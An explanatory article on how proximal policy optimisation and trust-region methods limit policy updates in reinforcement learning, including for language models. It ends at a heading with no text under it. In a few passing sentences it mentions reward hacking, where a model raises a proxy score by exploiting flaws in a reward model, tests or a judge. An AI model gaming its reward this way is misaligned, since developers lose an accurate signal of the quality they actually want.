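# How proximal policy optimisation limits policy updates, and what happens when the reference model is refreshed

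## Why can one policy-gradient update be too large?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a score for them and adjusts itself to score higher. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI published it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers now also use PPO and algorithms derived from it to improve the answers of large language models that can already write.

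The methods in this family all limit how far training moves the model. There are two different limits, which people often confuse. Clipping compares the model with the slightly older version that produced the latest batch of data. A separate penalty compares it with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model with which training began. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting too far from its starting point over the whole of training, where it might score well only by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Clipping exists because the updates from a single batch can be far too large.

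### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, introduces basic reinforcement learning terms with the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, say 65°F. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each possible action. An untrained thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, so the temperature swings wildly. Through trial and error, it learns to heat the room when the room is cold.

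For a language model, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has already written. The action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The policy is the model itself, since it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The environment only adds the chosen token to the text, which gives the new state, and the reward usually arrives only once, for the whole answer. Lambert mostly treats the complete answer as a single action, which is equally valid because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The token view is more useful here because PPO computes its update token by token. Unlike the thermostat, which starts from nothing, a language model starts training with a great deal of ability that a bad update can destroy.

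The score that training maximises is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, meaning the quality that the developers actually want. For language models it commonly comes from one of these sources:

- **A learned reward model.** People look at pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train a second network to predict those choices as a numerical score.
- **A rule-based check.** A verifier compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on a program, the set-up that Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, describe as typical for reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.
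- **A model judge.** A language model reads the answer and grades it according to written instructions.

Reward models, tests and model judges are all imperfect substitutes for the true reward. A reward model can learn to favour long answers, a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a judge misses errors that its underlying model fails to recognise.

### The policy gradient

A reward on its own says little about whether to encourage an action. An answer that scores 0.7 is a success if the policy usually scores 0.4 on that prompt, and a disappointment if it usually scores 0.9. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the policy was expected to do from that state:

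$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ when the policy chooses the action. PPO usually estimates $V$ with an additional network, the value network.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO without a value network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that answer. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt have no effect on the update.

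With advantages in hand, the policy gradient is short. Schulman and colleagues give the usual estimate, which is an average over the $N$ actions in a batch:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at step $t$, and $\hat A_t$ for the estimated advantage of that action. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the weights so that the action becomes more likely. Multiplying by the advantage means that the weights move in that direction if the action went well and in the opposite direction if it went badly. Training then adds $\hat g$, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, to the weights.

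A policy-gradient update can be too large because the gradient is the slope at the current weights and gives no information about how far from them that slope still holds. Suppose a policy has two actions and a single weight $w$, and takes the first action with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 0$ the two actions are equally likely. If the policy takes the first action and its estimated advantage is 1, the gradient is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.05 and the first action becomes 51.2% likely, which is a reasonable response to one observation. With a learning rate of 10, the same gradient moves the weight to 5 and the first action becomes 99.3% likely, which is too large a change for one observation.

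Small steps do not fully solve this, because they add up. About a thousand steps at the lower learning rate, all on that same observation, would also raise the first action's probability to 99%. Generating data takes a lot of time or computation, which makes it tempting to use each batch more than once. After the first step, though, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. The new policy would take the sampled actions in different proportions, and the advantages measure how those actions did when the earlier policy chose all the later actions.

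Schulman and colleagues write that taking several plain policy-gradient steps on the same batch of data is "not well-justified" and often produces destructively large updates. They also tested reusing data with no limit on the update, using a slightly different objective, and report that the plain one did no better. They ran each version three times on each of seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version without a limit averaged −0.39, while versions with some limit averaged between 0.62 and 0.82. The negative average comes from a single task, a running robot called half cheetah, on which the unlimited version did far worse than a random policy, but a failure that severe on one task in seven is still a serious weakness in a training method.

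### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

Capping how far the weights can move does not reliably limit how much the policy's behaviour changes. OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a tutorial page on PPO's predecessor, warns that seemingly small differences in weights can lead to very large differences in performance, "so a single bad step can collapse the policy performance."

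To compare behaviour directly, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a policy that used to pick between two tokens with probabilities of 50% and 50%, and now picks them with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The divergence of the new policy from the old one is

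$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.37 \text{ nats.}$$

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric. Swapping the two policies in this example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37, so it is worth checking which order an algorithm uses.

The toy policy shows why distance in weights is a poor measure of how much a policy changes. Moving $w$ from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the first action from 50% to 73%, a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. Moving $w$ the same distance from 6 to 7 raises it only from 99.75% to 99.91%, a divergence of about 0.0007 nats. By this measure, the first step changes behaviour roughly 170 times as much as the second. A large language model uses the same billions of weights for every text, so an update that makes one answer more likely also alters the probabilities in texts outside the batch.

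Long answers magnify the effect. A model that avoids a fatal error at each token with probability 0.999 will complete a 500-token answer without one about 61% of the time. If an update lowers that probability to 0.99, a divergence of only 0.014 nats per token, the model will succeed about 0.7% of the time. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this example exaggerates the damage, but it shows how a change that looks negligible at any one token can ruin whole answers.

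How much a given set of data changes a model also depends on the model. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of the open language model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same randomly assigned rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average over 16 runs, while the later version gained 4.5. One run of the later version went from 13.5% to 80%. These figures are for 500 updates rather than one, and random rewards are unusual, but the spread would have been hard to predict from the data alone.

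### When the policy generates its own next data

In supervised learning, later batches usually correct a bad update because the training set stays the same. A reinforcement-learning policy generates its own training data, so a bad update also affects the data it later learns from. In the toy example, the oversized step left the second action with a probability of 0.7%, so the policy now samples it about once in 150 attempts. If that action was the better one, there will be very little data to correct the mistake.

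*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies an extreme case of this in simulated auctions. A policy bids repeatedly against a threshold of 5. Bids below the threshold lose and earn nothing, while bids above it win and earn more the closer they are to it. The best bids are therefore just above the threshold. An update based on winning bids can overshoot and move most of the policy's bids below the threshold, where every return is zero. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies each direction of change by the return that followed the action, so a batch made up entirely of losing bids gives a gradient of exactly zero and can't move the policy back above the threshold.

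The experiments follow that pattern. All the policies started with bids around 10, well inside the winning region. At one learning rate, all three REINFORCE runs improved briefly and then fell to almost no reward. An actor-critic algorithm, which learns a value network alongside the policy, improved for longer, but all three of its runs also collapsed and did not recover during training. A learning rate ten times lower avoided collapse within the experiment, but learning was very slow. When Kumar and colleagues capped the size of every update, REINFORCE kept a high reward in every setting they tried.

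That is fairly direct evidence that the size of updates caused the collapses, at least for REINFORCE. Some actor-critic runs collapsed even with the cap. Near one of these collapses, the researchers found that the value network's estimates were so wrong that losing bids looked better than winning ones. Such errors can push the policy in the wrong direction, which a limit on step size cannot correct. The experiments also used small networks, with three runs per setting, in an environment with an unusually sharp cliff.

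Language models can show a similar curve. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a run in which REINFORCE trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, on competitive programming. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. I would not put much weight on this result, because the preprint still contains placeholder citations and the curve does not show whether the fall came from a single oversized update or a slow loss of variety in the model's answers. Still, it suggests that a high score early in a run does not prevent a later collapse.

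### Three policies to keep apart

Limiting how far a model moves requires comparing it with something, and PPO-style training of language models involves up to three versions of the same model.

| Version | What it is for | When it usually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | The model in training, with the weights it has at this moment | At every gradient step |
| Old policy | The snapshot against which clipping compares the current policy; in plain PPO it also generates the batch | Once per batch, when the current policy replaces it |
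| Reference model | The model from which the KL penalty measures distance | Often never; some runs replace it with the current policy from time to time |

At the start of training, the current policy, the old policy and the reference model are usually identical. The current policy changes at the first gradient step. According to Lambert, developers commonly take one to four steps on a batch before they update the old policy, so it stays within a few steps of the current one. The reference model stays fixed unless someone refreshes it, so after a thousand batches it is still the model from the start of training.

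## How did trust-region methods bound the update before PPO?

To find a better policy, the trust-region methods that preceded PPO use data from the old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. They limit each update to the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one for the estimate to hold.

### Predicting performance from old data

The theory usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total of these discounted rewards under policy $\pi$. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that links the performance of any two policies. Without their rescaling of the rewards, it reads:

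$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{new}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_{\text{new}}(s)$ is how often the new policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $A_{\text{old}}$ is the advantage under the old policy. The proof uses the fact that an action's advantage equals, on average, its reward plus $\gamma$ times the old policy's value at the next state, minus the old policy's value at the current state. When we add up these advantages along a run of the new policy, discounting later steps, each next-state value cancels with the value subtracted at the following step. This leaves the total discounted reward minus the old policy's value at the starting state, which is how much better the new policy did than the old one would have done from there.

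The identity is exact, however different the two policies are, but $\rho_{\text{new}}$ is unknown until someone runs the new policy. The surrogate objective gets around this by keeping the old policy's state distribution:

$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

An algorithm can estimate this from the old batch by multiplying each sampled action's advantage by the probability ratio, $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$. The ratio corrects for the new policy choosing actions in different proportions, but not for it ending up in different states.

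A small example shows how much that matters. Suppose a model writes two-sentence replies and earns a reward of 1 if it apologises exactly once. Its chance of apologising is the same in each sentence, whatever it wrote before, and is 10% under the old policy. With only two steps, the reward doesn't need discounting.

| New probability of apologising | Surrogate | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
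| 10% (no change) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.46 | 0.18 |

In the old data, nine replies in ten reach the second sentence without an apology, so adding one there looks like a good idea. At a 90% apology rate, most replies have already apologised by then, and a second apology loses the reward. The surrogate gives 1.46, which is impossible when the highest reward is 1, and the true performance has not improved. For the small move to 20%, the estimate is nearly right, because the surrogate and the true performance have the same value and slope at the old policy and the error grows with the square of the change. Moving eight times as far makes the error 64 times as large, 1.28 instead of 0.02.

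### A guarantee that allows only tiny steps

Kakade and Langford controlled this error by mixing policies. At each step, the mixed policy follows a promising candidate policy with a small probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. Until it takes its first action from the candidate, it visits the same states as the old policy. Errors can arise only if it follows the candidate at least twice, so they are proportional to $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small.

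This let them calculate a value of $\alpha$ that guarantees improvement. With a discount of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, values normalised to the same range, and a candidate whose average advantage is 0.1 on that scale, their formula gives $\alpha = 0.00025$, so the new policy would follow the candidate about once in 4,000 steps. Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks because each update can add another network to store and run.

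Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of policies. Their paper introduced the algorithm of the same name, usually shortened to TRPO. The bound is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

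where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. (It has nothing to do with PPO's clip range, which papers also write as ε.) One of their proofs imagines both policies drawing their actions with the same random numbers. If the policies are similar, they nearly always pick the same action. The surrogate already accounts for the first disagreement, so an error requires at least two, and the squared probability of a disagreement is never larger than the KL divergence.

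The right-hand side of the bound equals $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$ when the policy does not change, so any new policy that raises it above that value must perform better than the old one. An algorithm that maximised the right-hand side at every update, using exact advantages, would never make the policy worse.

The problem is the size of $C$. For a discount of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1,

$$C = \frac{4 \times 1 \times 0.99}{0.01^2} = 39{,}600$$

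A divergence of 0.01 nats in a single state would subtract 396 from the guaranteed performance. The surrogate could not rise enough to offset this, because the discounted visits add up to 100 and no advantage exceeds 1, which limits the rise to 100.

The possible gain is also far below 100 for small changes. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds how far probabilities can move for a given KL divergence, limits the gain to about $141\sqrt{K}$ if the policy changes by at most $K$ nats in every state. The gain can exceed the penalty of $39{,}600K$ only when $K$ is below about 0.000013. A policy that chooses between two equally likely actions could then raise the probability of one from 50% to at most about 50.25%.

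Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tightened the bound in *Constrained Policy Optimization* by replacing the largest divergence with an average over states, but they still judged the guaranteed steps too small to be practical. Language-model training usually does not discount rewards, which would make $C$ infinite, so Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived separate bounds for it in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

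### What TRPO does instead

TRPO drops the penalty and sets a fixed limit on the average divergence:

$$\text{maximise } L(\pi_{\text{new}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\text{old}}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big] \le \delta$$

Schulman, Levine and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01 nats in all of their experiments. For the policy with two equally likely actions, one update can then raise the probability of one action from 50% to about 57%. This limit is nearly 800 times the largest divergence that the literal bound could justify in the example above.

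A smaller penalty would also have allowed larger steps, but "Trust Region Policy Optimization" reports that it was hard to choose a penalty strength that worked reliably. The method limits the average divergence across states because limiting the largest would require a separate constraint at every state. One task, balancing a pole on a cart, was small enough to try both. Limiting the largest divergence made learning somewhat slower, but the effect was similar.

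### The natural gradient

To solve this constrained problem, TRPO starts from the natural gradient. The plain policy gradient points in the direction that raises performance fastest for a given change in the weights, but equal changes in weights can cause very unequal changes in behaviour, as the toy policy with one weight showed. The natural gradient points in the direction that raises performance fastest for a given change in the policy's action probabilities. Amari (1998) developed it for neural networks and related models in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, and Kakade (2001) adapted it to reinforcement learning in *A Natural Policy Gradient*.

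The calculation uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how sensitive those probabilities are to each combination of weights. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

The natural gradient is $F^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the plain gradient. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ shortens the step along directions that change behaviour a lot and lengthens it along directions that barely change it.

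Kakade tested the natural gradient on a problem with two states, where staying in one gave twice the reward of staying in the other. With the plain gradient, the policy first learned to stay in the less rewarding state. This cut the share of time it spent in the better state from 20% to about one part in ten million, so learning there almost stopped. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster. Kakade used exact gradients, so noisy data cannot explain the difference. Real problems are rarely this extreme, but the natural gradient also improved much faster than the plain one in the video game Tetris.

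### How TRPO takes a step

Each TRPO update collects a batch with the old policy and estimates the advantages. It then computes the plain gradient $g$ of the surrogate and turns it into a step as follows.

1. **Find the direction.** TRPO needs the vector $x$ that satisfies $Fx = g$. Inverting $F$ directly is impractical because a network with $n$ weights has a matrix with $n^2$ entries. The largest policy in the paper, with 33,500 weights, would already need about 1.1 billion. TRPO uses the conjugate gradient algorithm, which approaches the solution by repeatedly multiplying $F$ by a vector. Software can compute those products without ever storing $F$.
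2. **Set the length.** If the approximation above were exact, the update $\Delta\theta = \sqrt{2\delta / (x^{\top}Fx)}\;x$ would use up the whole KL allowance.
3. **Check the result.** The approximation can fail, so TRPO measures the surrogate and the actual divergence at the proposed weights. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence exceeds $\delta$, it shortens the step and tries again. This is the line search.

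The toy policy shows why the line search is needed. At $w = 0$, where both actions are equally likely, the formula gives a step of 0.28 and the actual divergence is almost exactly 0.01 nats. At $w = 6$, where the first action has a probability of 99.75%, the formula gives a step of 2.8. If that step lowers $w$, the first action's probability falls to 95.9% and the divergence is 0.032 nats, more than three times the limit. Halving the step reduces the divergence to 0.004 nats. Schulman, Levine and colleagues report that without the line search, TRPO occasionally took steps large enough to ruin the policy's performance.

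### The guarantee that TRPO loses

In practice, TRPO does not guarantee that every update improves the policy. Its line search checks the surrogate objective, which can rise while true performance falls. A KL limit of 0.01 nats is far too loose for the theoretical bound to rule this out. The theory also assumes exact advantages, but TRPO uses estimates.

Averaging weakens the protection further. If a state accounts for one visit in a thousand, the policy there can change by almost 10 nats while the average stays below 0.01. In the earlier example, replies that had already apologised were also rare, but they were the ones that mattered after the update.

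Achiam and colleagues worked out what an average constraint can still guarantee. They measured the divergence in the opposite order from TRPO, but their argument works either way round. An update that solves the constrained problem exactly can reduce performance by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon' = 1$, the limit is a loss of about 1,400. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so a guarantee of losing no more than 1,400 is worthless in practice. The formula does show that a smaller $\delta$ reduces the worst case, but the case for a value like 0.01 has to come from experiments.

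In those experiments, TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, with results averaged over five runs. A natural-gradient method with a fixed step size, tuned for the best final performance, managed the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forwards. Since the two methods differ mainly in how they set the step size, this is good evidence that limiting the divergence at every update helps. TRPO beat earlier methods on only some of the seven Atari games tested, and the researchers ran each version just once per game.

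### Why TRPO is costly for large networks

Schulman, Levine and colleagues used ten conjugate gradient iterations per update, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. Done naively, this would take up more than 90% of the total computation. They found that they could calculate the matrix-vector products on a tenth of the data without much harm, which reduced the extra computation to roughly that of one additional gradient.

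That accounting comes from networks with at most 33,500 weights. The conjugate gradient method stores several vectors with one entry per weight, and for a model with seven billion weights, each vector takes 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The line search adds further passes through the model. All this work produces only one update per batch, which in the robot experiments contained between 50,000 and a million simulated steps. Qi and colleagues also describe TRPO as difficult to scale because it needs second-order information, meaning how the slope changes as the weights change.

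TRPO also restricts the design of the network. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues call it incompatible with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and with sharing weights between the policy and the value network. They wanted TRPO's reliability from ordinary gradient steps. They found that going back to a KL penalty with a fixed, moderate strength was not enough, because the right strength can differ between problems and even change within a single run.

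## What does PPO's clipped objective do at each step?

PPO replaces TRPO's constrained problem with an objective that ordinary gradient steps can maximise. For each action in the batch, the objective stops rewarding further change in the action's probability once the change exceeds a set proportion, such as 20%. PPO can then take many small steps on the same batch, whereas TRPO takes a single step and checks the result.

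### The training loop

Training repeats a cycle that Schulman and colleagues set out in a few lines of pseudocode:

1. Run the old policy, which at this point is identical to the current policy, for a fixed number of steps. Record each state, action and reward, along with the probability that the policy gave to the action.
2. Estimate the advantage of every recorded action.
3. Divide the batch into minibatches and take a gradient step on each one, going through the whole batch several times.
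4. Discard the batch, replace the old policy with the current one and return to step 1.

Clipping needs only the recorded probabilities from the old policy. These stay fixed during step 3 while the current policy changes, so the software doesn't need to keep a second copy of the network. For each action, the software divides the current probability by the recorded one. In *Lecture 3*, a set of slides that accompanies the textbook, Lambert points out that the "old logprobs" in some language-model code are these numbers, saved when the model generated the text.

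In the 2017 robot experiments, each batch contained 2,048 simulated steps, split into minibatches of 64. PPO went through each batch ten times, taking 320 gradient steps per batch and about 156,000 in a run of a million simulated steps. With one update per batch, as in TRPO, the same run would have had fewer than 500 updates.

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a guide to reproducing OpenAI's official code, explains that the code shuffles the batch and splits it into minibatches, so each pass uses every recorded action once. The guide lists drawing each minibatch at random from the whole batch as a common mistake, because some of the data may then never be used.

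By the end of step 3 the batch is out of date, so PPO discards it and generates the next one with the updated model.

### Estimating the advantages

PPO usually estimates advantages with a method called generalised advantage estimation. The method starts from the difference between what happened at one step and what the value network expected:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. It then adds up these differences over the following steps, giving less weight to later ones:

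$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the 2017 experiments used 0.95. Suppose a language model has two tokens left to write, and there is no discounting. The value network predicts a reward of 0.6 before the first token and 0.7 after it, and the finished answer receives a reward of 1. The differences are $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$ for the first token and $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$ for the second, so the first token's advantage is $0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.385$.

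With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage would be 0.1 and would depend entirely on the value network's estimate for the first token. With $\lambda = 1$, it would be 0.4, the actual reward minus the original expectation. This removes the effect of errors in the later estimates, but the first token's advantage then also includes the effect of randomly sampling the second token.

The value network also lets a batch end in the middle of an episode, because its estimate for the last state in the batch replaces the rewards still to come. This is useful for Atari games, which can run for 100,000 steps.

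Before using the advantages, the official code also normalises them within each minibatch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A small positive advantage therefore becomes negative if the minibatch mean is higher, and the action is treated as a bad one. According to the ICLR Blog Track guide, a large study by Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this normalisation made little difference to performance.

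### The clipped objective and its four cases

If $r_t(\theta)$ stands for the probability ratio $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ of the action at step $t$, the clipped objective, which training tries to maximise, is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\Big(r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\;\; \text{clip}\big(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon\big)\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

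The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that range. The first term inside the minimum is TRPO's surrogate, and the second is the same surrogate with the clipped ratio.

As long as the ratio stays within the range, the two terms are equal and clipping has no effect. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage. The table gives the four possibilities for a clip range of 0.2:

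| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the action's probability |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the action's probability |

If a token's probability was 20% under the old policy and is now 26%, the ratio is 1.3. If the token was a good choice, the objective has already reached its maximum of 1.2. Raising the probability to 30% would leave the value at 1.2, so the gradient is zero. If the token was a bad choice, the policy has moved the wrong way. The objective is −1.3 and would improve if the probability fell, so the gradient pushes the probability back down.

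At a ratio of 0.7, the token's probability has fallen from 20% to 14%. If the token is bad, the gradient is zero because the probability has already fallen enough, but if the token is good, its probability should not have fallen, and the gradient pushes it back up.

When the gradient is nonzero, it equals $\hat A_t\, r_t(\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is the plain policy gradient for that token multiplied by the ratio. All else equal, the correction is therefore stronger for a bad token at a ratio of 1.3 than for a good token at 0.7.

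OpenAI's tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization* gives a simpler form of the same objective. Each term is $\min(r_t, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t$ when the advantage is positive and $\max(r_t, 1-\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t$ when it is negative. Only the upper end of the clip range matters in the first case, and only the lower end in the second.

Implementations often add two terms. If the policy and the value network share weights, which TRPO did not allow, the objective subtracts the value network's squared error. It can also include an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy's choices random enough to explore. Schulman and colleagues used both terms for Atari games and neither in their comparison on robots.

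### Why clipping alone is not enough

Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms lets PPO correct a bad token whose probability has risen too far. With the clipped term alone, a bad token at a ratio of 1.3 would score −1.2, and it would still score −1.2 if its probability rose from 26% to 90%. The gradient would be zero over that whole range, so that sample couldn't correct the mistake. With the minimum, a rise to 90% gives a ratio of 4.5 and a score of −4.5, and the gradient keeps pushing the probability down.

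Such mistakes are common because all samples update the same weights. A step that makes a phrase more likely where it helped can also make it more likely where it did harm. When a later minibatch includes a sample where the phrase did harm, that sample's gradient must be able to undo the change.

Taking the minimum also makes the clipped objective a lower bound on the surrogate, because each sample's term is at most as large as its unclipped term. This is much weaker than the bound behind TRPO, which is on the policy's true performance. The surrogate can greatly overestimate that performance, as with the model that apologised in 90% of its sentences, so a lower bound on the surrogate does not guarantee that the policy has improved.

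*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) rewrites the clipped objective as the plain surrogate minus a penalty. At a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +1, the surrogate is 1.3 and the penalty is 0.1, the amount above the limit of 1.2. The paper also shows that clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample. The strength is zero until a sample passes its limit, and then takes the value that cancels the surrogate's gradient for that sample.

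This is close to a restatement, because the penalty strength is chosen to produce that result. But it makes it easy to see how clipping differs from an ordinary KL penalty, which applies one strength to the whole batch.

### Why clipping does nothing at the first update

At the first gradient step on a new batch, the current policy is identical to the old one, so every ratio is 1 and no sample is outside the clip range. The gradient of $r_t$ at that point is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, so the gradient of the clipped objective equals the plain policy gradient.

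The toy policy with one weight starts with two equally likely actions and learns from a single observation of the first action, with an advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. After eight steps on the clipped objective, the ratio is 1.195, just inside the clipping range. The ninth step raises the ratio to 1.218, outside the range, and the action's probability to 60.9%. The gradient is then zero, so further steps on that observation change nothing, whereas plain policy-gradient steps would keep raising the probability.

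Clipping has no effect until the policy has moved, so it can't prevent the oversized first step that this policy takes at a learning rate of 10. PPO therefore still needs a sensible learning rate.

A run that takes only one update per batch gets no benefit from clipping. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with a version that replaces clipping with a smooth penalty. The two methods are equivalent with a single update on the full batch, so the researchers had to take several updates per batch to find any difference. In the 2017 robot experiments, only the first of the 320 steps on each batch had every ratio equal to 1.

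Developers can monitor clipping through the clip fraction, the share of samples on which clipping is active. The official code records this fraction along with an estimate of the KL divergence between the old and current policies.

Schulman and colleagues also measured the size of the first complete update in a run that taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop. They evaluated the objective at points along the line from the old weights to the updated ones and beyond. The clipped objective was highest at the updated policy, whose KL divergence from the old policy was about 0.02 nats, twice the limit that TRPO used. The objective can peak like this because samples whose probabilities have moved far enough in the right direction stop raising it, while those whose probabilities have moved in the wrong direction keep lowering it.

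### A penalty on distance from the old policy

The PPO paper contains a second algorithm, which does without clipping and charges for KL divergence from the old policy:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t - \beta_{\text{old}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The loop is the same as before, except that the algorithm adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically. The developer sets a target for how far the policy should move with each batch. After the last minibatch, the algorithm measures the actual divergence. It doubles $\beta_{\text{old}}$ for the next batch if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, and halves it if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5.

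With a target of 0.01 nats, a divergence of 0.02 doubles the penalty's strength and one of 0.005 halves it, while a divergence between about 0.0067 and 0.015 leaves it unchanged. The new strength applies only from the next batch, so a single update can overshoot the target. Schulman and colleagues saw this occasionally, but found that the strength adjusted quickly and that its starting value hardly mattered.

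This penalty is easy to confuse with the one developers add when they train language models, especially because papers write the strength of either one as β. The language-model penalty measures distance from the reference model. Çağatan and colleagues write out the GRPO objective, which limits updates with both a clipped ratio to the old policy and a separate KL penalty towards the reference model.

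A penalty on divergence from the old policy resets to zero at the start of every batch, because the current policy replaces the old one. A model could therefore move 0.01 nats in the same direction with each of a thousand batches and incur the same small penalty every time. A penalty on divergence from a fixed reference model grows as those moves add up.

The two penalties also usually measure the divergence in opposite orders. The 2017 penalty takes the divergence of the old policy from the current one, while the language-model penalty takes the divergence of the current policy from the reference.

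According to Lambert, training can take only one gradient step per batch without the old policy's probabilities, and it risks reward hacking without the reference model. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward.

### The 2017 comparison

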